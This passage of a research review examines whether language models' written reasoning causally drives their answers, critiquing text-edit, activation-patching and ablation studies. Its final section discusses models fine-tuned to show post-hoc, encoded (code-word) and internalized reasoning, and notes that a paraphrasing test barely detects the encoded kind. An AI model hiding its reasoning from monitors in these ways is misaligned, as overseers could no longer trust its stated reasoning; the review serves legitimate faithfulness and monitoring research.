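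Larger models followed the edits far more often. Qwen3 followed them 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. Gemma 3 went from 27% at 1 billion to 98% at 12 billion, and Llama 3 from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend in their largest models, on questions those models could often answer without reasoning.

The small models scored low mostly because they lost track of the boxes, not because they found the answer by another route. No model repaired more than 6% of the edits. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B made some other error in 77% of cases, and Llama 3.2-3B gave no valid answer in 54%.

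The models needed the written steps on all but the shortest problems. Xin called a model capable if its unedited steps were correct up to the edit position in at least half of the problems, and 12 of the Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models met this standard. Without written steps, these 12 averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, which is what guessing would give. On problems with only two swaps, the accuracy of post-trained Qwen3 models without them rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest.

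Qwen3-14B's written line decided its answer even on many problems where the model didn't need to write one. The model followed 99.6% of the edits, or all but about seven of the 1,800. Even if all seven exceptions were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed at least 97% of the edits there, although it could solve more than half of such problems without writing anything.

Xin argues that a model could repair an edit only by silently redoing every earlier swap. This seems too strong, because the model can still see the correct line just above the edited one and would need to redo only one swap from there. The capable models could presumably do that, but they almost never did. This may be partly because the prompt contains three worked examples in which each line updates the one before, with no room for comments or checks, so a model that copies the format has little opportunity to check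 earlier lines.

### Accuracy, size and training

Across all 25 models, how often a model followed edits was almost perfectly correlated with how accurate its unedited steps were (r = 0.99). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model must be able to carry out swaps to continue from a false arrangement. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edited one. The table gives both results for Qwen3, with the base model listed before the post-trained model.

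| Qwen3 size | Steps correct up to the edit | Follows the edit, all problems | Follows the edit, own steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22% / 23% | 16% / 18% | 39% / 44% |
| 1.7B | 53% / 93% | 38% / 85% | 58% / 86% |
| 4B | 97% / 96% | 93% / 91% | 93% / 91% |
| 8B | 98% / 89% | 93% / 94% | 93% / 94% |
| 14B | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |

The restriction raised the smallest models' scores, but larger models still followed edits more often. Among the 12 capable models, the rank correlation between size and how often they followed edits was 0.80. Xin concludes that small models' answers depend less on their steps, even when the steps are correct.

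The control does not quite support that conclusion, because it checks only the steps before the edit. A model must also carry out the swaps after the edit, and weaker models often make mistakes in those. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was correct up to the edit position in 53% of problems but solved only 3% of the 24-swap problems. When it failed to follow an edit, it nearly always made some other error, and it repaired only 5% of edits. A model that reads the false line, uses it, and then makes its own mistake would produce the same figures. Larger models could therefore follow edits more often because they carry out the later swaps more reliably, rather than because they depend more on the text.

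From 4 billion parameters upward, post-training made little difference to how much the model relied on its written steps. Where the model's own steps were correct, reliance differed by at most 0.03 between the base and post-trained versions. At 1.7 billion, the two versions differed greatly in both reliance and accuracy. Reliance may have stayed the same in the larger models because, on the longer problems, they had no other working method that training could have shifted them to.

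The compressed copy was Qwen3-4B quantized to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression lowered the rate of following edits from 0.913 to 0.869, probably just because it made the model less accurate. Other errors rose from 7% to 11%, while repairs fell from 2% to 1%. Repairs should have become more common if compression had moved the model onto a direct path.

These results come from one artificial task, one kind of edit and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes long free-form reasoning before it replies. None of the OLMo checkpoints could track the boxes well enough to show how reliance develops during pretraining. The largest models followed nearly every edit, so the data cannot show whether reliance would fall again in models that can track many swaps without writing them down.

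### Easy questions and hard ones

Ordinary questions give a model more ways to reach the right answer despite a false step. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion.

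The researchers sorted the continuations into three types. In *silent bypass*, the model reaches the right answer as if the edit were not there. In *self-correction*, it corrects the error. In *error propagation*, it ends with a wrong answer. The table covers 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH).

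| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before editing | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |

On easy questions the model usually reached the right answer despite the corrupted step, but on hard ones it was far more likely to end up wrong. Error propagation followed the same order in Llama-3.1-8B, at 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%.

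GSM8K was also the only set with numerical edits, so Jia and Mu added the missing combinations. Verbal edits on GSM8K propagated 6.5% of the time, close to the 3.9% for numerical ones. Numerical edits on BBH's multistep arithmetic propagated 64.5% of the time. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

The regression understates the importance of edit type. Multistep arithmetic was the top level of the difficulty scale, and the data at that level included only numerical edits, so the regression could not separate the effect of edit type from that of difficulty there. Verbal edits on the same arithmetic task propagated to the answer only 18.6% of the time. An edit evidently has to change the quantity the model is computing to affect the answer.

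The comparison within MMLU is cleaner because every subject used the same question format and the same kinds of edit. Error propagation rose from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, to 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36%. But if the model either knows the answer or guesses at random among the four options, more than half of its correct answers at 36% accuracy would be lucky guesses. A sentence asserting another option could easily change such a guess. The text would then have swayed the model towards an option, whereas in the box-swap task it supplies an intermediate result that the next step needs.

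DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did not fit the pattern. Its error propagation was 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking learned in reasoning training. However, they edited the numbered steps that the model writes after its thinking section. If that section was still in the context, the model could have taken the right result from it.

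### How the labels changed the result

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations which of the three types a continuation would be. They first labeled continuations largely by keyword, counting "wait" or "actually" as self-correction, and a probe reached 99.9% accuracy on these labels. But some of the inserted edits contained such words themselves, so the labels partly reflected which kind of edit the experimenters had made. The probe had mostly been detecting the inserted edit rather than how the model treats its reasoning. When a language model relabeled the unclear cases, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%, compared with about 67% for always choosing the most common type.

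Between 4% and 89% of the continuations with right answers counted as bypass rather than self-correction, depending on the instructions given to the judging model. Error propagation is a more reliable category because it depends on the final answer. Two people labeled 500 continuations and agreed on every one about whether the error had propagated. Their labels matched Jia and Mu's 96.2% of the time.

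Most of the remaining mismatches were on BBH, where the software that extracted answers sometimes recorded a stray "A" as the model's choice. In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, the human labelers counted 6 wrong answers, compared with 11 under the original labels. The three question sets stayed in the same order in the sample, but BBH's lead over MMLU shrank.

### Edits to late steps

The position of an edit matters too. In Jia and Mu's data, error propagation fell from 33.5% for early edits to 22.5% for late ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined position step by step, using the model's confidence instead of its final answer. They corrupted one step, deleted the rest, and compared the result with the full, correct reasoning. Let LD be the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and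 its score for the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. Their measure is

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

A value of 100 means the corruption eliminated the correct answer's lead, 0 means it left the lead unchanged, and a negative value means it increased the lead.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step that does the most damage on average when corrupted, excluding the first step. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little. Their detailed results vary more widely, with the horizon at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and at steps 9 to 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. On PrOntoQA, a logic task with invented categories, it was at step 11 of 16 for Gemma-2-9B but at the last step for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so those two models showed no decay. Some decline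 after the horizon also follows from the definition, since every other step must score lower than the maximum.

When late edits have less effect, it may be because the unedited earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a late error also had fewer remaining steps to spread through.

Gemma's result on PrOntoQA is the strangest. The model answered 99% of the questions correctly, and its average NLDD was −52.5, so corrupting the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer on average. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma had computed the answer beforehand and that its reasoning got in the way. Gemma may have computed the answer beforehand, but text with no influence would score 0, so the strongly negative score shows that the text still affected the computation, though not in the direction its content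 would suggest.

### What a repaired answer proves

Xin found that larger models follow false steps more often, while others found that larger models recover from them more often. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems with one wrong calculation. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2. It did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

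Xin attributes the difference to the kind of error, since a wrong sum contradicts numbers that are still in the question, whereas a false arrangement of boxes looks as valid as the true one. But the line above the false arrangement also contradicts it, so it probably also matters whether a model is free to comment on the error. Aravindan and Kejriwal's models could write whatever they liked. When a partial solution claimed that $40 − $7 was $89, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated $33 and said the solution had a typo. In another problem, GPT-4o-mini was given the incorrect sum 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the 54 through to a wrong answer.

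The experiments suggest that a model follows a false step when it cannot readily check it, or when the format discourages checking. Gemma could recompute a sum from a GSM8K question but often had no reliable way to check a false claim in college mathematics. The box-swap models could have checked the false step, but they were filling in a template.

A repair such as Gemini's is poor evidence of a direct path, because the corrected value went into the text before the model used it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that such repairs are common in reasoning models. They edited the reasoning of nine models on problems all nine could solve, and in most conditions the models almost always recovered. Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of the text in unedited reasoning. They became more frequent right after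 an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Expressing doubt seems to help models recover from some edits. When von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after an early edit that started an unrelated line of thought, the success rate on logic problems rose by 20.5 points, but it rose by only 0.9 points when the early edit was a wrong step. They also found that paraphrasing the reasoning removed many expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore does not necessarily mean the original wording contained a hidden code, because the new wording may make the model less likely to check its work.

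Silent repair is better evidence, but it can also happen in several ways. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguished errors in copying a number from errors in a new calculation. After a copying error, the right value still appears earlier in the text. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from calculation errors that the experimenters had repeated later in the text. Yee and colleagues count any unannounced recovery as unfaithful, but if the model took the right value from an earlier line of its reasoning, the answer still depended on the written text. A recovery uses a direct path only if it draws on the question or on hidden states computed from the question.

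Even such a recovery, as in the seat-counting example, shows only how the model treats damaged text. Models also appear to rarely repair errors silently in reasoning that nobody has edited. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched for errors that a model had made itself and then silently corrected, and found them only on questions the model had probably seen in training. However, models may not treat an edited step as foreign. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models were only slightly able to tell when someone had altered their reasoning.

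When Qwen3-14B answers C B A D without repairing the edited line, that line has decided the answer, but the network may also have computed the true arrangement and not used it. Hidden states can contain more than the text shows. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the activations at the first reasoning step ranked a failing chain above a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the words. Editing the text cannot show whether the network also computed the true arrangement, because an edit changes both the words and the hidden states at those words. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) separates the two by keeping the written step and replacing the activations behind it.

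## Intervening on activations instead of text

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Abhiram Bhupatiraju and Rayan Nyaupane compared the results of applying activation patches and ordinary text edits to the same reasoning steps.

### The same steps, edited and patched

The task is a chain of lookups among made-up words. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow two to six relations in a row, writing down each intermediate word before it answers.

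Suppose the prompt states that Brel's mentor is Tovin, Tovin's rival is Grask, and Mupel's rival is Sorn. Asked for the rival of Brel's mentor, the model writes "Step 1: Tovin", then "Step 2: Grask", and answers Grask. The experimenters then run the model on a second prompt, in which Brel's mentor is Mupel, and save the hidden states at the word "Mupel" from one layer. They rerun the original problem and replace the hidden states at "Tovin" in step 1 with the saved ones. The text still reads "Tovin", but a model that uses the hidden states at step 1 should now answer Sorn. The patch counts as a success only if the model gives that exact word, which would be unlikely if the patch had merely damaged the computation.

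Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 76.9% of 851 patches at layer 8 of 36, compared with 11.3% of patches at random positions. Replacing the word in the text instead produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched steps, the rate was 11.4 points higher for text edits than for patches. The answer switched only under the text edit at 111 steps, and only under the patch at 14.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, and they recommend treating text-based scores as upper bounds. They suspect that a model may reread the edited transcript because it has become inconsistent. But a model that rereads the text is also relying on it. The gap between the effects of text edits and activation interventions shows that some of the text's influence did not pass through the replaced hidden states.

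The patches probably miss some influence too. When the experimenters patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model rewrite all its reasoning from scratch, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original word in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it. The patch score is therefore closer to a lower bound on reliance than to a corrected value.

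The gap was largest on the easiest problems, falling from 20.2 points with two lookups to 6.6 points with six. Qwen3-4B's patch score stayed between 75% and 79%, so the gap must have narrowed because the text score fell, from roughly 97% to 84%.

In contrast, Qwen3-1.7B's patch score fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take as a sign that the weaker model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get harder. But its text score was 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so it must have fallen steeply too. Both tests require the model to carry out the remaining lookups correctly from the altered step, and this model solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format, compared with 224 for Qwen3-4B. Lost accuracy could therefore explain much of the fall, as with the small models on the box-swap task. The share of patches that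 left the original answer unchanged would help separate the two explanations, because a model that bypassed its steps would keep that answer.

### A score for the whole chain of thought

A patch can also target all of the reasoning at once. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compare a prompt that contains reasoning with one that leaves it out. At a given layer, they copy hidden states from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning. They then measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls, and call this drop D_cot. As a control, they patch the same number of random positions outside the reasoning, average over several draws, and obtain D_ctrl. Negative drops count as zero. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for the layer is

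CMI = max(0, D_cot − D_ctrl) / max(D_cot + D_ctrl, 0.001).

If the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, they set the index to zero to avoid magnifying noise. With drops of 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A value of 1 means only the reasoning positions mattered, and 0 means those positions mattered no more than the control positions. The table gives the index averaged over all layers and the average share of layers in which it was above zero.

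| Model | Mean CMI | Active layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

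Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning matters more than model size, since Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores far above phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. They attribute the top score to a mixture-of-experts design, in which different tokens pass through different parts of the network.

The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, even in two columns omitted here, the number of layers and the list of active layers. Two models from different developers are unlikely to match this exactly, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

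Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a score near zero may not mean bypass. Attention may move the content of the reasoning to other positions in an early layer, after which patching the original positions has no effect. Similarly, in the lookup task, patching the same steps in Qwen3-4B worked at layer 8 but had stopped working by layer 20. Averaging the index over every layer also gives a low score to a model that uses its reasoning in only a few layers.

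The evidence behind the table is thin. It comes from the first 20 questions in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The reasoning came from the prompt rather than the models, and consisted of facts, subquestions and evidence from the data set, followed by "Let's think step by step." In a separate test on ten TruthfulQA questions, that phrase alone stood in for the reasoning. The index was close to zero on nearly all of them, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe as near-total bypass, although the phrase contains no reasoning that a model could bypass.

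In a third test, they gave DialoGPT-large 20 word problems from GSM8K with worked solutions. The index was zero on five problems and as high as 0.868 on the others. They suggest that the model relies more on the text when the calculation is harder. But given only the question, the model assigned the correct answer a probability below 1% on every problem, so the test mostly concerns answers it would almost never have given on its own.

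The control also has a weakness. The prompts with and without reasoning are identical up to the end of the question, and a hidden state depends only on the text up to its position. A control patch at a position in the question therefore replaces a state with an identical copy, so it cannot be used to measure how much harm patching does in general.

Qwen3-4B scores zero in this table, yet it followed 91% of the edits in Xin's box-swap task. It also followed 77% of the activation patches in the lookup task, so the difference between text and activations cannot explain the zero. Those two tasks require a sequence of intermediate results, while a yes-or-no question leaves more room to answer from memory. Each of Xin's edits also had a specific predicted effect, whereas the CMI removes the reasoning and measures whether the probability of one fixed answer falls. That probability may not fall if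 the model can get the answer from the question. The CMI also ranks Qwen3-1.7B above Qwen3-4B, the reverse of their order in the lookup task. Its zero for Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use reasoning it writes itself.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Researchers who study networks by *ablation*, which means removing a component or replacing its output, have long faced a related problem, which is that later layers can compensate for the change. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model about 1,200 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score,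 also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together made up for most of the lost score.

Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect. They add that the network may be best at withstanding the removal of its more important components.

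One well-mapped case is how GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help it produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

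Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head with and without the main heads in place, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are gone. This ranking placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

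Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what goes wrong. Let Y be the model's score for the right answer. Its first subscript is 1 if the component under study carries the right information and 0 if the experimenter has corrupted it. The second subscript does the same for everything that bypasses the component. Then

effect of removal = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

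effect of restoration = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀,

and the effect of removal equals the effect of restoration plus the interaction.

The formula also applies to written reasoning and the direct path. If a model answers correctly whenever either the reasoning or the direct path is intact, then Y₁₁, Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ are all 1, and Y₀₀ is 0. Removing the reasoning has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0, while restoring it in a run where both routes are corrupted has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. The interaction is −1, which exactly cancels the reasoning's contribution. A test that only removes the reasoning would therefore give this model the same score as one that never uses its reasoning.

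Restoration misses the opposite case, in which the model needs both routes. Only Y₁₁ is then 1, so removal has an effect of 1 and restoration has an effect of 0. Running both interventions at least shows whether the two routes interact.

The two measures often disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure and found a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the paired prompts differed in one word, but only 0.15 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Medium. The interaction tends to grow with the distance between the original state and its replacement. Small, targeted patches, such as swapping one made-up word for another, are therefore preferable to the CMI's comparison of a prompt full of notes with one that has none. The effects of separate components also don't sum. In GPT-2 Small, corrupting all 144 attention heads did less damage than corrupting only the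 26 in the known circuit.

Information spread over many components can produce the same misleading null result. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, took attention-head outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B as it wrote out its reasoning on word problems and inserted them into runs where it answered directly. Inserting one head's output at a time had no meaningful effect, but inserting many together moved the model towards the answers it gave with reasoning. Outputs from a different problem also had some effect, so they probably transferred, in part, a general way of processing such questions rather than the result of a particular step. Dalton's attempts to change carries inside Olmo-3 may likewise have failed because the computation was distributed, or just because the interventions were limited.

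### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the apparent repair after a component fails comes from components that were active all along, although the word "backup" suggests a component that switches on in response to the failure.

They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these core neurons, the experimenters set their signal to a range of strengths λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its original value, at λ = −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit r contributed to the verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

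E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part that does not depend on the core signal, and γ_r is how strongly the unit is coupled to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 of those slopes negative. They call the units with negative slopes "counterweights" because these units push against the core neurons. Deleting a core neuron weakens this push, and the result looks like repair.

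The main evidence is that the response was roughly linear. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

A counterweight can still look dormant. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1, the unit contributes nothing at λ = 1 and a full point at λ = 0, even though its coupling stays the same. Gong and colleagues' dormant backups could therefore follow the same law. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. Seven of them followed this law, and all seven were counterweights.

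This explanation may not hold everywhere, because the main experiments covered one task and one answer token, and the later units studied were ones whose output favored or suppressed words about truth and falsity. If it does hold, an ablation shifts the balance among existing routes without creating a new one. That shift still makes the deleted part look less important than it was. Ablation studies also become harder to compare, because λ depends on whether a value is replaced with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

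### An edit that changes the route

Models often visibly repeat themselves in their written reasoning. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add 256 pairs of three-digit numbers. They put its reasoning into a fixed format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", and tested whether each number depended on the ones before it.

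In one test, the researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 instead of 541. It did in 21.1% of cases, which would normally suggest that the model made little use of the written 511. Next, they kept the text the same and replaced the hidden states at that number, one layer at a time. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly produced 641, while earlier and later ones mostly left 541 unchanged.

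Kang and colleagues propose that the early layers detect the mismatch and that attention then shifts away from the altered number. A patch in the middle layers would come too late to trigger this shift, and a patch in the last layers would come after the network had used the number.

To test the proposal, they recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited additions and imposed them on the edited problems. The model then followed the edit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from 20 edited additions, so using another problem's attention patterns does not by itself explain the higher figure. In an ordinary run, the model apparently relies on the second 511 far more than the text edit suggests, and the edit itself reduces that reliance.

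In the lookup task, text edits gave a higher score than activation patches, but here they gave a much lower score than patches in the middle layers. A score from text edits is therefore not a dependable upper bound on reliance.

The redundancy is clearest in what happened when Kang and colleagues changed one copy of a number or both:

| Change to the reasoning | Next result follows the change |
|---|---|
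| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Together, the two copies fully determined the next result, but testing each one separately would suggest that neither mattered much. Similarly, changing only the last written mention of the sum never changed the final answer, but changing the last two changed it 99.2% of the time. When the two copies of 511 disagreed, the model usually kept the original result, which Kang and colleagues think it worked out from the numbers in the question. The model often gave substantial probability to both the original and altered results in the same run, so it does not seem to use only one route at a time.

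It remains unclear how the network registers an edit. Subtracting a direction associated with backtracking from the hidden states raised the rate at which the model followed the edit from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited states was barely aligned with that direction, and Kang and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

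They also let the model continue freely after an edit and labeled 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model openly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In another 10.0% it inserted an extra calculation that restored the correct sum, such as turning an unwanted "252 + 500" into "252 + 500 − 325". In the remaining 13.3% it left the error uncorrected but still gave the correct sum. These last two patterns suggest that the model already had the answer, but this evidence comes only from runs with a planted error.

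The attention result is strongest for the second addition in the chain. At the step where the model first restates the final sum, imposing either kind of attention pattern made it less likely to follow the edit. Three-digit addition is also easy enough that the model may not need written steps, so it can probably bypass them more easily here than in a long box-swap problem.

Patches can also mislead by changing the output through a representation the model does not normally use. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that such a patch can open a dormant pathway, though Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this. Even so, if a patch produces the predicted answer, such as Sorn, that is fairly strong evidence that the model can use the patched content. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence, because the model may never have used the patched part, another copy or route may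 have taken over, or the test may have made the model stop using it.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between versions of a model. Suppose patching the reasoning changes 80% of answers before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. The new version may have stopped using the text, or it may still use the text as before but have gained a second route that takes over when the text is disturbed. Only the first change would reroute the computation in ordinary use. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to disturb the reasoning and the direct path separately and then together, making sure to disturb every copy of the relevant result.

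## Testing the tests on models whose reasoning is known not to carry the answer

A test of whether a model relies on its written reasoning would be more credible if it had given the correct result on a model already known to bypass that reasoning. Researchers have begun to build such models.

### Three failures and three measures

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) distinguish three failures much like those that Lanham and colleagues suspected. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the answer comes before the reasoning. *Encoded reasoning* depends on a private convention, such as a fixed code word for each digit. In *internalized reasoning*, the model computes the answer in its hidden states while writing words that do not express the computation.

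Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, so that each showed one failure. They fine-tuned another copy on ordinary reasoning as a healthy control. The tasks were making a string of 0s and 1s alternate with the fewest swaps, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. A different model, Qwen3-4B, scored 15–18% on these tasks without reasoning and 92.5–100% with it, so a healthy model should need its reasoning to do well on them.

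Each measure compares two probabilities. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its answer after its own reasoning, and q the probability of the same answer after the experimenters have intervened on that reasoning. Then

m = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q),

which lies between −1 and 1. *Necessity* is m when the experimenters remove the reasoning and tell the model not to write any. *Substantivity* is m when they replace the reasoning with an equally long text about an unrelated task. *Paraphrasability* is −m when another language model rewords the reasoning, so a negative value means that rewording made the answer less likely. The table gives the pattern that Liu and colleagues expected for each kind of reasoning, and the measure that detected it.

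| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | about 0 | positive | – |
| Post-hoc | about 0 | no prediction | no prediction | necessity |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive | paraphrasability |
| Internalized | positive | about 0 | about 0 | substantivity |

Because m depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms, it can be large even when the probability barely falls. In the seat-counting example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.10 would give 0.96, which seems right, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 would still give 0.35. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives 0.82, more than the 0.54 for a fall from 0.50 to 0.10. A model that is nearly certain of its answer can therefore appear to need its reasoning when it hardly does. Fine-tuning often makes a model more confident, which could raise its scores even if it relied on the text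 no more than before.

### What the measures detected

Liu and colleagues tracked the measures at four checkpoints during fine-tuning. They expressed each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Each measure moved further from its starting value in the model with the matching failure than in the healthy control.

The table simplifies the patterns. On the grid task, the paraphrasability signal was strongest at early checkpoints and then faded. Substantivity should not have changed in the encoded model, yet at the last checkpoint it was still below its starting value on the calendar task and above it on the grid task. The encoded and internalized models also had trouble staying accurate, which may explain some of these deviations.

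The paraphrasability signal was also small. In three versions of the test, the encoded model's average score was −0.020, −0.037 and −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043, 0.059 and 0.058. If healthy traces averaged zero with the same spread, and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen encoded trace would score below a randomly chosen healthy one only 63–72% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest running the measures on models in use. This seems realistic for batches of traces, whose average score could reveal the code, but not for flagging individual traces.

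The paraphrasing itself may explain the failure. On the grid task, the encoded model writes "minnow" for 1 and "salmon" for 2. A paraphraser instructed to preserve the meaning would probably keep these nouns, leaving the code intact.

Two of the detections were close to guaranteed. The prompt gave the post-hoc model the correct answer both when it reasoned and when the experimenters removed its reasoning, so almost any model could have answered correctly without reasoning. The internalized model's reasoning was already about an unrelated task, so the substantivity test replaced one irrelevant text with another. Both are useful sanity checks, since a measure that failed them would be worthless, but they do not show that the measures would detect a subtler failure.

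Liu and colleagues also say that the post-hoc model's reasoning cannot affect its answer. But their design ensures only that the model doesn't need the reasoning, and the model may still follow the steps it writes.

Only the post-hoc model resembles rerouting, because its text looks like ordinary reasoning. A reader would immediately notice a model calculating dates in reply to a question about a string of 0s and 1s, or counting in fish. The measure that detected the post-hoc model had the easiest task.

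### The same answer for different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) obtains its ground truth by changing what a model treats as true. Suppose one copy of a model has been changed to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

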